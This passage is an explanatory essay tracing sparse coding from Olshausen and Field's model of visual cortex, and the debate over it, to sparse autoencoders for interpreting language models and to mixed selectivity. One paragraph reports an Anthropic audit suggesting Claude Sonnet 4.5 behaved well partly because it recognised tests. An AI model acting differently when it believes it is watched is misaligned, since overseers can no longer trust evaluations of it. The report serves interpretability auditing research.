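where x is now a patch of an image, the columns of D are the atoms and z is the code. Both z and D have to make the following cost small:

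E = ‖x − Dz‖² + λ(S(z₁) + S(z₂) + … + S(zₘ)).

S is a function that penalizes spreading activity over many units. Olshausen and Field tried |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²), with similar results. If S(z) = |z|, this is the loss of a standard SAE, except that the units' activities can be negative and no encoder computes them.

In a made-up example, a patch has two pixels, with brightness (3.2, 3.9), S(z) is |z| and λ is 1. The dictionary contains (1, 0) for the left pixel, (0, 1) for the right pixel and (0.6, 0.8) for a pattern that covers both. Two candidate codes compare as follows.

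| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.2, 3.9, 0) | (3.2, 3.9) | 0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 |

The second code has the lower objective value despite its error, because it uses one atom instead of two. Adding a little of the first atom could remove the error, but the resulting exact code, (0.275, 0, 4.875), has a higher objective value of 5.15. Minimizing the objective therefore leaves a small error to keep another unit silent.

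Learning alternates between two steps. With D fixed, the algorithm solves for the best z for each patch, and atoms that overlap compete to explain it. With these codes fixed, it then adjusts each atom dᵢ in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the atom's value, averaged over many patches:

change in dᵢ = η × average of (x − Dz)zᵢ,

where η is a small learning rate. In the example, the error left by the second code is (0.2, −0.1). With η = 0.01 and only this patch, the third atom would move from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.61, 0.795), slightly closer to the direction of the patch. After many patches, the atoms come to point towards patterns that occur often and can each replace several others. As in an SAE, the algorithm also has to control the lengths of the atoms.

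Olshausen and Field used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 × 512 pixels. They filtered the photographs to keep coarse variations in brightness from dominating the error and to remove artefacts at the finest scale. Then they cut out patches of 16 × 16 pixels and trained 192 atoms on them, starting from random values and updating the atoms after every 100 patches. The dictionary settled after about 400,000 patches.

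Nearly all the atoms became small, oriented patterns of light and dark, at various positions, angles and scales, although the algorithm had not been told to look for edges. To compare them with physiological recordings, Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's response to single spots and found receptive fields very similar to the atoms. The average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 in simple cells, and the average ratio of length to width was 1.3, compared with about 2.

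The model did not account for cells that prefer one direction of motion, or for the strongly nonlinear responses of complex cells and of neurons at later stages. Its filters also did not cover the full variety found in V1. Later models came closer, including one that limits the number of active units rather than their total activity, and a network of spiking units that learns using only information available at each connection. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, noted that when atoms overlap, a unit's response to a pattern depends on whether another atom fits it better, so the response is no longer purely linear. Simple cells do show weak departures from linearity, which this competition between units might explain.

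### The penalty as a belief about the world

The cost function can also be read as a statement about probabilities. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, credits George Harpur and Richard Prager with pointing out that the squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise and the penalty to a prior over codes. In symbols,

P(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²) and P(z) ∝ exp(−β(S(z₁) + … + S(zₘ))),

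where σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets how strongly the prior favours small values. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the image is proportional to the product of these two. With λ = 2σ²β, the negative logarithm of the product is E / 2σ², up to a constant, so the code with the lowest cost is also the most probable one.

If S(z) = |z|, the usual L1 penalty, the prior is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The penalty log(1 + z²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution, which makes large values more likely. In the two-pixel example, β = 1 and σ² = 0.5 give λ = 1, and the second code is about eight times (e²·⁰⁵) as probable as the first.

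A Gaussian prior would reverse the choice, because it penalises the sum of squares and so favours many moderate values over one large one. The code (1.7, 1.9, 2.5) reproduces the two pixels exactly using all three atoms, and its sum of squares is 12.75, against 25 for the code with a single active atom. Sparseness is an assumption that the researcher brings to the images, and it has to be justified by how well the resulting model fits them.

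The prior is a product of one factor per unit, so it treats the units as independent. Olshausen suspected that this was wrong for natural images and suggested a prior that includes dependencies between pairs of units. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the same Bayesian reading to SAEs, whose penalty contains the same independence assumption.

On the probabilistic reading, the edge-like filters are also less specific evidence for sparseness than they seem. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski had published an algorithm for independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components in data. Olshausen showed that their algorithm maximises the same likelihood as sparse coding when there is no noise and there are as many units as inputs. On natural images, it also produces localised, oriented filters. A visual system that evolved to make its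 signals independent might therefore have much the same receptive fields as one that evolved to keep few neurons active.

### Tests in visual cortex

A more direct test is to measure how sparse the responses of V1 neurons are. Suppose that a neuron fires at rates r₁ to rₙ for n stimuli. A common measure of its sparseness is

(1 − (mean of r)² / mean of r²) / (1 − 1/n).

A neuron that responds equally to every stimulus scores 0, and one that responds to a single stimulus scores 1. A neuron that responds to four stimuli at rates of 4, 2, 1 and 1 scores 0.36. Researchers call this score lifetime sparseness when they calculate it for one neuron across many stimuli, and population sparseness when they calculate it for one stimulus across many neurons. A population can be sparse in one sense and not the other, for example if the same few neurons respond to every stimulus.

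William Vinje and Jack Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from V1 neurons in awake macaques. They simulated what a neuron would encounter as a monkey's gaze moved across a natural scene, and varied the visible area from the neuron's receptive field alone to a region four times as wide. The surroundings of a receptive field can't make the neuron fire on their own, but they can change its response to what lies inside the field. As the visible area grew, the responses became sparser, and pairs of neurons responded less alike. This supports the theory because animals normally see whole scenes, and the network seems to remove responses that the receptive field alone would have produced.

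However, a sparseness score is hard to interpret without a comparison, because any neuron that responds to edges at one angle is silent for most of a natural film, whether or not the cortex is organised to be sparse. *No Evidence for Active Sparsification in the Visual Cortex* (Berkes, White and Fiser, 2009) therefore compared sparseness during natural films in ferrets at different stages of development, and in rats that were awake or under different levels of anaesthesia. A sparse-coding model normally becomes sparser as it learns from images, so if the cortex works the same way, its activity should become sparser as a young animal develops.

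Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness. They found that both population and lifetime sparseness fell with visual experience, and that sparseness in rats was higher under anaesthesia than in the waking state. The anaesthesia result is odd if sparseness is a goal of normal processing. It also casts doubt on earlier reports of high sparseness in V1, many of which came from anaesthetised animals.

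Defenders of sparse coding have replied with simulations. In some sparse-coding models, each unit adjusts its sensitivity to keep its average firing rate near a target. If such a network starts out nearly silent, its activity can become less sparse during learning and still end up reasonably sparse, with realistic receptive fields. So falling sparseness during development doesn't rule out a sparse code in the adult. But if sparseness can either rise or fall during learning, the direction of change during development isn't much of a test of the theory.

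Before young mice opened their eyes, more than 75% of neurons in the upper layers of their visual cortex took part in each wave of spontaneous activity. One day after eye opening the figure was 36%, and in adults it was 12%. Sparseness therefore increased, unlike in the ferrets, but these figures are for activity without a stimulus. The same change took place a few days later in mice raised in the dark, so learning from images can't be its main cause.

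Anton Spanne and Henrik Jörntell (2015) criticised the theory more broadly in *Questioning the Role of Sparse Coding in the Brain*. They argued that researchers had credited sparse codes with advantages while overlooking their drawbacks, above all a reduced ability to generalise. They also argued that circuits with inhibitory cells and many silent connections can learn quickly and store a lot without extreme sparseness. Földiák rated generalisation in sparse codes as good, but the two positions are partly compatible, because generalisation suffers seriously only when a code is nearly local. The objection applies most strongly to theories that treat sparser codes as always better.

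Objects in a scene hide one another, but the linear model adds its atoms together as if they were transparent. In one comparison of sparse-coding models by how well they fitted natural images, the best model was very sparse but only modestly overcomplete. V1 has a far higher ratio, with roughly 500 neurons for each fibre in the optic nerves. Some of those neurons deal with motion, colour or depth, which a model of still grey patches leaves out, but efficient description of such patches clearly doesn't fully explain the size of V1.

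### Ten thousand neurons at once

Most of these tests measured neurons one by one or in small groups. In *High-dimensional Geometry of Population Responses in Visual Cortex* (2019), Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 V1 neurons at once in awake mice that were shown 2,800 natural images, each twice. They used a microscope to detect a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron fires. They then computed the principal components of the responses, which are patterns of activity across the population, and measured how much of the variance in each component recurred when the images were repeated. This removed fluctuations unrelated to the images.

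The variance followed a power law, with the nth component having close to 1/n of the variance of the first. If the first component has a variance of 100, the tenth has about 10, the hundredth about 1 and the thousandth about 0.1. The later components are small but numerous, so components 101 to 1,000 together have about as much variance as components 11 to 100. The power law in the cortex remained when the researchers filtered the images to remove their own power law, so it did not simply come from the images.

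Under a strict version of efficient coding, the curve would instead be flat, because neurons would remove all correlations from their responses and every component would have the same variance. At the other extreme, a code that used only a few components would be highly redundant and resistant to noise, but could distinguish fewer images. The mouse cortex lies between these extremes, and Stringer and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for its position.

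Suppose that images vary along d dimensions and the variance of the nth principal component of the neural responses falls as 1/nᵃ. Stringer and colleagues proved that a must be at least 1 + 2/d for the code to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the image cause only small changes in the response. For natural images d is very large, so the limit is close to 1, and they measured a value of about 1. When they reduced the images to eight or four dimensions, the limit rose to 1.25 or 1.5, and the variance fell more steeply, as predicted. For gratings that differed only in orientation, the limit is 3, and the variance fell more steeply still. The mouse cortex thus seems to spread its responses over nearly as many dimensions as it can without losing smoothness.

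A hypothetical local code shows the drawback of spreading variance more evenly across components. If each of the 2,800 images activated its own neuron, all with equal strength, the variance would be the same in almost every component. But two nearly identical photographs would produce responses as different as those to a face and a forest, and a tiny change in the image could switch the population from one pattern to another.

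These results count against complete decorrelation, but not directly against sparse coding. Rotating the whole set of activity patterns can turn a sparse code into a dense one without changing the variances of the principal components, so the same curve is compatible with either. The results add a constraint that is missing from Olshausen and Field's objective, which depends on how well and how sparsely each image is described, not on whether similar images get similar codes.

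### A theory of cortex and a method for data

Sparse coding is well supported as a description of cortical activity. Cortical neurons are quiet most of the time, as expected given how much energy firing uses, and Vinje and Gallant found that responses become sparser still when the natural image extends beyond a neuron's receptive field. The claim that V1 receptive fields suit the structure of natural images is also well supported, although statistical independence explains the shapes of these fields about as well as sparseness does.

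The evidence that the cortex maximises sparseness is much weaker. Berkes and colleagues found changes in the opposite direction to the one this claim predicts, and the best reply makes the theory compatible with those changes but still doesn't predict them. Barlow himself came to value sparse activity because it makes probabilities easy to estimate, which requires only enough sparseness to avoid confusion. As Lubana and colleagues recount, population recordings also led some neuroscientists to abandon the idea of independent units with one meaning each, in favour of structured patterns across many neurons. On present evidence, sparseness looks like one of several pressures on the visual cortex, along with smoothness and the needs of learning.

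None of this determines whether the algorithm is useful for other data. Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested it on artificial images composed of a few randomly chosen pixels, gratings or small overlapping wave patterns. In each case it recovered the components they had used to build the images. The test worked because the images were sums of a few independent parts, and that could also be true of a language model's activations even if it is not true of the brain.

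## How the cortical model became a tool for language models

### Sparse codes for words

Researchers first brought sparse coding to language through word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that an algorithm derives from the words that tend to appear near a given word, so "shirt" and "trousers" get similar lists. People usually can't interpret the individual numbers. In 2012, Brian Murphy, Partha Talukdar and Tom Mitchell computed sparse word vectors without negative values and gave people a word-intrusion test. Each question showed five words, four of which had very high values on one dimension of the vectors, and the judge had to find the fifth. People can only do this reliably if the four words have something recognisable in common. Precision was 46.33% with dense vectors and 92.33% with the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

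In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) converted trained word vectors into vectors 10 to 20 times as long, with more than 90% of their entries at zero. They minimised squared error plus an L1 penalty, and cited Olshausen and Field for the idea of an overcomplete code. To test whether the new dimensions were interpretable, they asked judges to find the intruder among words with high values on the same dimension, such as "identity" among "naval", "industrial", "technological" and "marine". Judges found it 71% of the time with the new vectors, compared with 57% with the originals. The average score on seven language tasks also rose, from 71.0 to 75.2.

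Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, offered a reason why such a code should fit. Under a simplified statistical model of text, the vector of an ambiguous word is the average of the vectors that its senses would have separately, weighted by how often each sense occurs. If "tie" meant clothing in 600 of 1,000 occurrences and a drawn match in the other 400, then

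v(tie) ≈ 0.6 v(clothing) + 0.4 v(drawn match).

To test this, they merged random pairs of words into invented ones, trained new vectors and compared the invented words' vectors with the predicted averages. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary.

They then used sparse coding to work backwards from the sums, allowing each word at most five of about 2,000 atoms. For "tie", four atoms pointed to clothing, league seasons, match scores and wiring, and the fifth, opera singing, was a mistake. The algorithm could have used negative weights, but most were positive. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the topics in use explain a word's appearances better than absent topics do.

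The senses of a word add up in its word vector because that single vector has to cover every use of the word. In a transformer, each occurrence of "tie" has its own activation, so evidence from word vectors doesn't show that activations are sums of concepts.

### From word vectors to transformers

Olshausen took part in an early attempt to find out. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) applied non-negative sparse coding to BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to what the earlier layers passed on, so Yun, Chen and colleagues expected directions to persist and learned one dictionary for all layers. As in the cortical model, an iterative algorithm solved for the code of each activation, taking 1,000 steps each time.

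One atom had its highest values on the word "left". At the input, these uses included the left hand and the left wing of a party, but by layer 4 they were all verbs, as in "he left Italy". Yun and colleagues checked this on a corpus in which people had labelled each word's part of speech. A classifier that used only this atom's value at layer 4 recognised the verb with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specially for the task, so one number did about as well as the whole model. Another atom responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", a pattern that a researcher testing BERT for grammatical categories would be unlikely to look for. None of the 200 words that activated it most at layer 6 fitted this description, but 95.5% of those at layer 10 did.

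Interest grew in 2022, when Anthropic researchers used small artificial networks to show how superposition can arise. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge responded with an interim report on SAEs. They generated artificial data from known sparse directions and found that an SAE with an L1 penalty could recover those directions. Olshausen and Field had tested their algorithm in a similar way, using images made of known parts.

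Two groups extended this to language models in 2023. Huben and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations that pass between the layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Training an SAE took under an hour on a single graphics processor. GPT-4 wrote a description of the texts that strongly activated a latent, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the latent's values on other texts. The latent's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, latents scored far better than principal components, independent components or single entries of the activation. By layer 4 they scored about the same as independent components, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage over the alternatives. Even in layer 1, the first five latents had scores ranging from −0.11 to 0.57, so the descriptions often predicted the values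 only roughly.

The reconstructions also lost information that the model uses to predict the next token. When Huben and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 with the SAE's output, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely tokens and choosing among 40.

Bricken and colleagues used a smaller model, with one layer and 512 model neurons, but trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the one they examined most closely had 4,096. The researchers had first tried to avoid superposition by training language models with sparse activity, in the extreme case with only one model neuron active at a time, but the model neurons were still polysemantic.

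Suppose four contexts, A to D, are equally common, each has a different correct next token, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token perfectly, but in the other contexts it has to split its prediction evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model splits its prediction between two tokens in every context, and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron is therefore better for prediction. This is an example of Földiák's point that sparseness doesn't determine what units mean.

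Bricken and colleagues also tried established iterative methods for finding sparse codes. They preferred an SAE because it can handle billions of activations, and because a more powerful method might recover concepts that the language model itself cannot read out. The SAE's one-pass encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the two should be similarly able to separate overlapping concepts.

### The two models part by part

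The SAE keeps the equation for reconstruction and changes most of what surrounds it.

| Part | Cortical model (1996) | Sparse autoencoder | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | patches of photographs | activations of a trained model | changed |
| Reconstruction | weighted sum of atoms | weighted sum of atoms | kept |
| Sparsity | separate penalty on each unit | the same in ReLU SAEs, a limit or charge on the number of active latents in later ones | kept, later changed |
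| Computing the code | solved anew for each patch | one pass through a trained encoder | changed |
| Competition between overlapping atoms | part of solving for the code | none, apart from the ranking in TopK | dropped |
| Sign of the code | positive or negative | zero or positive | changed |
| Atoms per input dimension | 0.75 (192 for 256 pixels) | often 8 or more, up to 256 | changed |
| Purpose | theory of visual cortex | instrument for inspecting a model | changed |

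SAE latents resemble neurons more closely than the units in the original cortical model do, because they can't be negative. A neuron's firing rate can't be negative either, so the brain would need two neurons to represent one of the model's signed units, one for a pattern of light and dark and one for its reverse. An SAE similarly needs two latents to represent opposite directions.

The change of purpose affects how researchers judge success. Olshausen and Field could compare their atoms with receptive fields that physiologists had already measured. An SAE's latents have no such counterpart in the language model, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests, such as whether people can interpret the latents or whether changing them has the expected effect.

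An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, so there can be infinitely many codes that reproduce a given activation exactly, and the choice among them depends on the prior. If a dictionary has no more atoms than dimensions and none is redundant, there is at most one such code.

### What each kind of SAE assumes

To see how the prior affects a single latent, suppose that its atom has length one and is at right angles to all other active atoms. If the atom's score is s, an L1 penalty gives the latent a cost of

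(s − z)² + λz,

which is lowest at z = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. The best encoder in this case is therefore a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2. In the earlier example of the French contract, λ was 0.2, which is why strengths of 2 and 1 came out as 1.9 and 0.9. This shrinkage is a direct result of the prior, here the positive half of the Laplace distribution, under which larger values are always less probable.

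A JumpReLU SAE instead adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss for each active latent. Leaving a latent off adds s², the error that remains, while switching it on at its full value adds λ. The loss is therefore lower with the latent on when s is above √λ, and reducing its value would only add error. With λ = 0.04, a score of 0.19 becomes 0 and a score of 0.21 stays at 0.21. In practice, training finds the thresholds. The corresponding prior makes each latent very likely to be off, but treats all values as equally likely if it is on. This seems a more natural assumption for many concepts, since a strong presence of French isn't obviously less likely than a weak one.

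TopK corresponds to the stranger assumption that every activation contains the same number of concepts, whether the token is a comma or a surname in a legal citation. Under this assumption, all codes with k active latents are equally plausible and codes with more are impossible.

A binary code assumes that concepts are either present or absent, like the on/off units in Földiák's comparison of coding schemes. Faruqui and colleagues made their sparse word vectors binary by setting every positive value to 1. Average performance on the seven tasks was 0.6 points higher than with the graded values, so the strengths seem to have carried little useful information for these tasks. In 2025, Lucia Quirke and colleagues tried binary latents in SAEs. The latents were easier to interpret, but reconstruction was worse and more latents were active on a very large share of tokens. When the researchers adjusted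 the interpretability scores for how often latents were active, ordinary SAEs scored slightly higher.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

Barlow's original proposal was about information, and sparse activity was one way to economise. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, return to something close to it. They imagine sending a friend the code for each activation, along with the decoder. For a large dataset, the one-time cost of the decoder hardly matters. If the code has k active latents out of m, and each value takes B bits, the message needs at most about

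k(B + log₂ m) bits,

because for each active latent it has to specify both which one it is and how strong it is. A larger dictionary usually reduces k but raises log₂ m, so beyond some point making the code sparser also makes the message longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues look for the shortest message at a given reconstruction error, following a principle known as minimum description length (MDL), and call the result an MDL-SAE.

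They illustrate this with GPT-2, whose activations have 768 numbers. An existing SAE with 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the activation directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, each possible sequence of 128 tokens could have its own latent. They give 13,993 bits for this case, but they get that by multiplying 7 by log₂ of the number of latents, whereas their formula adds the two. Adding them gives only about 2,006 bits. The SAE's message is still the shortest, but the difference between it and the sparsest code is much smaller than published. The comparison also favours the SAE because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

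Counting bits can also discourage an SAE from splitting concepts unnecessarily. Suppose that concepts A and B are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. An SAE could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version is always sparser, here with 0.19 active latents on average instead of 0.20, so an L1 penalty or a count of active latents would never favour the two-latent version if reconstruction were equally good. However, the three latents need about 0.95 bits per activation and the two latents 0.94, so counting bits slightly favours keeping the concepts separate. If A and B instead occur together 8% of the time, the three latents need only 0.69 bits, and a latent for the combination becomes worthwhile.

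Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same error. The sparsest SAEs learned atoms that looked like whole digits, and the least sparse ones learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned atoms like pen strokes, which can be reused in several digits. This result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the atoms by eye, and digits are much simpler than language. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried to rank their SAEs by the total information in the autoencoder and the data. The measure didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed, because SAEs with hundreds of active latents could score well if their error was low. Comparing only SAEs with equal error avoids that problem.

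A short description, such as a compressed file, can be unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that a person can understand each latent separately and then combine the explanations. This requirement resembles Barlow's later objection to compressed codes.

### Dead latents and silent neurons

Some latents permanently stop activating during training. In an SAE that Huben and colleagues trained on MLP layers, with twice as many latents as model neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to interpret, too few to form an overcomplete dictionary. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of latents that had been inactive for many training steps, to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

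Neurons also have ways to avoid falling silent. In 1998, Gina Turrigiano and colleagues blocked activity in cultured cortical neurons for two days and found that the neurons' excitatory connections became stronger. Raising activity made the connections weaker. Each neuron's connections changed by roughly the same factor, which would restore its firing rate without much changing which inputs it responds to most. This kind of self-regulation is called homeostasis.

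Resetting dead latents resembles this only loosely. A neuron can respond to its own average activity, whereas a reset uses the reconstruction error of the whole SAE and gives the latent a new preference. Resetting also does nothing about latents that are active too often. Sparse-coding models that hold every unit near a target rate are closer to biology, but the same rule could harm an SAE. For example, Arabic script is so rare in Bricken and colleagues' data that a latent held to a target rate of 1% would have to respond mostly to other things.

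### Are the latents the model's own concepts?

An SAE could describe activations well without identifying anything that the language model uses. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by measuring effects on the model's output, which play no part in training the SAE. When they removed the Arabic latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its SAE had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the original Arabic latent. The latent is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, although Arabic script is an easy case and other latents can differ considerably between training runs.

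Huben and colleagues used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They replaced Bob's name with another, ran the model on the changed sentence, and copied the values of selected latents from that run into the original one. To shift the model's prediction by a given amount, they had to change fewer latents than principal components. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage, so in this task sparsity helped to isolate what the model was using. However, when they varied the strength of the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly. If there were a single correct number of concepts per activation, the curve might have had a bend.

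The ease of interpreting latents is weaker evidence. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, yet automatic methods rated their latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that text already consists of distinct, nameable items, and a random network preserves enough of this structure for an SAE to find it. A latent for the letter "W", one of the five that Huben and colleagues list for layer 1, might come from the text in this way. Latents from trained models were more abstract by one simple measure, so training may still affect what an SAE finds. But a high average interpretability score can't establish that an SAE has found something the model learned.

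Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a more practical test in 2025 using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect a concept from a model's activations. If latents matched the model's concepts, a probe that used a few latents should need fewer examples than one that used the whole activation, and should be less affected by incorrect labels. They compared the two on 113 datasets, including cases where examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or test data differed from the training data. Probes on SAE latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement.

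This counts against the strongest claims for SAEs, since a good prior should have helped under these conditions. It doesn't settle whether the model's concepts are sparse, because an SAE with the right assumptions may still lose information in its reconstruction or have no latent for the relevant concept.

Peng and colleagues recommend using SAEs to find concepts that nobody had in mind, such as the unit conversions in BERT, and the probing test doesn't cover this use either. Rajiv Movva and colleagues introduced one such application in 2025. It takes an SAE trained on vectors that represent whole texts, selects latents that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks, and has a language model describe those latents. The descriptions are hypotheses that researchers can test on new data without the SAE.

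Developers also use SAEs to audit models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic researchers looked for latents that had become more active during training. Some responded to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing directions of this kind made the model misbehave more in some tests, which suggested that its good behaviour there depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. As of 2026, this kind of exploration is the best-supported use of SAEs. Researchers can use latents to decide where to look, then check what they find with a probe, an intervention or further examples.

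## Mixed selectivity and superposition: two ways a unit can respond to many things

Researchers built SAEs partly because they could not give a polysemantic model neuron a single label. Physiologists had the same difficulty with the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for flexible behaviour. Many of its neurons respond to several aspects of a task at once, in combinations that look disordered. Some neuroscientists came to think these combinations are useful in themselves, whereas language model researchers have mostly treated them as a side effect of limited space.

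### Adding and combining

*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines a neuron with mixed selectivity as one whose activity depends consistently on two or more statistically independent variables. Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes per second at rest, 8 when a certain picture appears and 9 when a certain tone plays. If it fires 12 when both occur, the two effects add up (5 + 3 + 4), and its mixed selectivity is linear. If it fires 20, or doesn't fire at all, its mixed selectivity is nonlinear.

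The difference matters when reading information from the neurons. Mice learn which foods are safe by smelling them on the breath of other mice. In an example from Tye and colleagues, a mouse smells either banana (C = 0) or strawberry (C = 1) on another mouse, and later finds a banana (S = 0) or a strawberry (S = 1). It should eat the fruit only if the two match. This is a version of the exclusive-or problem, in which neither variable is useful without the other.

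Consider a downstream neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Let R(C, S) be that total. If every input neuron responds to one variable, or mixes the two linearly, then

R(0, 0) + R(1, 1) = R(0, 1) + R(1, 0).

To signal a match, both totals on the left would have to be above the threshold and both on the right at or below it. The left side would then have a larger sum than the right, but the two sums must be equal, so no choice of weights works, however many such neurons there are. Adding a neuron that fires only when both variables are 1 solves the problem. With weights of −1 for C, −1 for S and 2 for the added neuron, the total is 0 for the two matches and −1 for the two mismatches, and a threshold of −0.5 separates them.

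The activity patterns for the four situations can be plotted as points in a space with one axis per neuron. With pure or linear mixed selectivity, the points are the corners of a rectangle, and no flat cut separates one diagonal pair from the other. The nonlinear neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, which turns the rectangle into a tetrahedron, and a flat cut can then divide the corners into any two groups.

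### The monkeys' memory task

In 2013, researchers tested whether prefrontal neurons provide this kind of code. They analysed the activity of 237 neurons from two monkeys trained to remember two objects and their order. Each trial showed one of four objects and then a different one, with a delay after each. The task alternated between recognition and recall in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In recognition trials, the monkey then saw a test sequence and had to release a bar if it matched the original sequence. In recall trials, it saw three objects and had to look at the two remembered ones in the right order.

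The experiment had 24 conditions, from four possible first objects, three remaining choices for the second and two versions of the task. Many neurons combined these variables nonlinearly. One responded mainly to objects A and D, and only when they followed object C in the recall version.

To find out whether such responses carried usable information, the researchers added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both versions of the task, while preserving differences between individual conditions. A decoder reading the whole population could still tell the versions apart, and did so more accurately later in the trial, when the monkey had more to remember. The same was true of the identities of the two objects.

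The dimensionality of a set of activity patterns is the smallest number of axes that can specify them all. Noise makes it hard to measure directly, because random fluctuations spread the patterns in every direction. The researchers instead estimated how many yes-or-no classifications of the conditions a linear readout could perform on trials it had not been trained on. If this number is N, the estimated dimensionality is

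d = log₂ N.

There are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to assign "yes" or "no" to 24 conditions. The prefrontal code allowed all of these classifications, so d was 24, the maximum. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single variable, with as much noise as the real ones, gave fewer than 8 dimensions and so fewer than 256 classifications. Neurons that each responded to just one of the 24 conditions would also have reached the maximum, but the recorded responses were too dense to be explained this way.

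The estimate describes a somewhat idealised population. The researchers combined neurons recorded at different times, and created additional neurons by relabelling the objects in the recorded responses to simulate larger populations.

When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell. This comparison covered the 12 recall conditions and used 121 neurons with enough error trials. The estimate was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could still identify both objects equally well on error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten what they saw. The difference between correct and error trials remained after the linear part of each neuron's response was removed, but became negligible after the nonlinear part was removed. Differences in the number of trials, average firing rate or variability did not explain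 the fall.

This is a correlation, and something else could have disturbed both the nonlinear responses and the monkey's choice. But *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports similar evidence from mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn. In retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, exclusive-or information per cell was 86% lower on error trials than on correct ones.

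Simple models produce mixed selectivity by connecting neurons to their inputs at random. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* that fixed random connections only partly explained the prefrontal recordings. Mixing can also be useful for tasks that don't involve an exclusive-or problem. In *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) found that model populations with nonlinear mixing led to far fewer decoding errors than those without it, for the same number of spikes.

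### Telling things apart and treating them alike

If every combination has its own pattern, an animal can learn any rule about the combinations, but what it learns about one may not carry over to another. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied this problem in neurons that mix their inputs through random connections. The neurons need to respond differently to similar inputs (discrimination) but in the same way to noisy versions of one input (generalisation), and the fraction of neurons that are active controls the balance between the two.

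A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each neuron adds up many randomly weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. The totals for an item and a noisy copy of it have a correlation of 0.9, and those for two combinations that share only some components have a correlation of 0.5. Raising the threshold makes the code sparser. The last two columns show how many of the neurons active for the item are active again.

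| Neurons active for each item | Active again for a noisy copy | Active again for a different combination |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% |
| 10% | 69% | 32% |
| 1% | 54% | 13% |

With the densest code, the response to the noisy copy stays close to the original, but so does the response to the different combination. The sparsest code separates the combinations but loses almost half of its active neurons to noise. Barak and colleagues found that the best fraction of active neurons depends on the task and was close to 10% in the realistic cases they analysed. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* reports a similar optimum of 10–15% in a simulation of part of the hippocampus. That optimum dropped to 4–5% when new neurons kept replacing old ones, so there is no single ideal level of sparseness to copy into an SAE.

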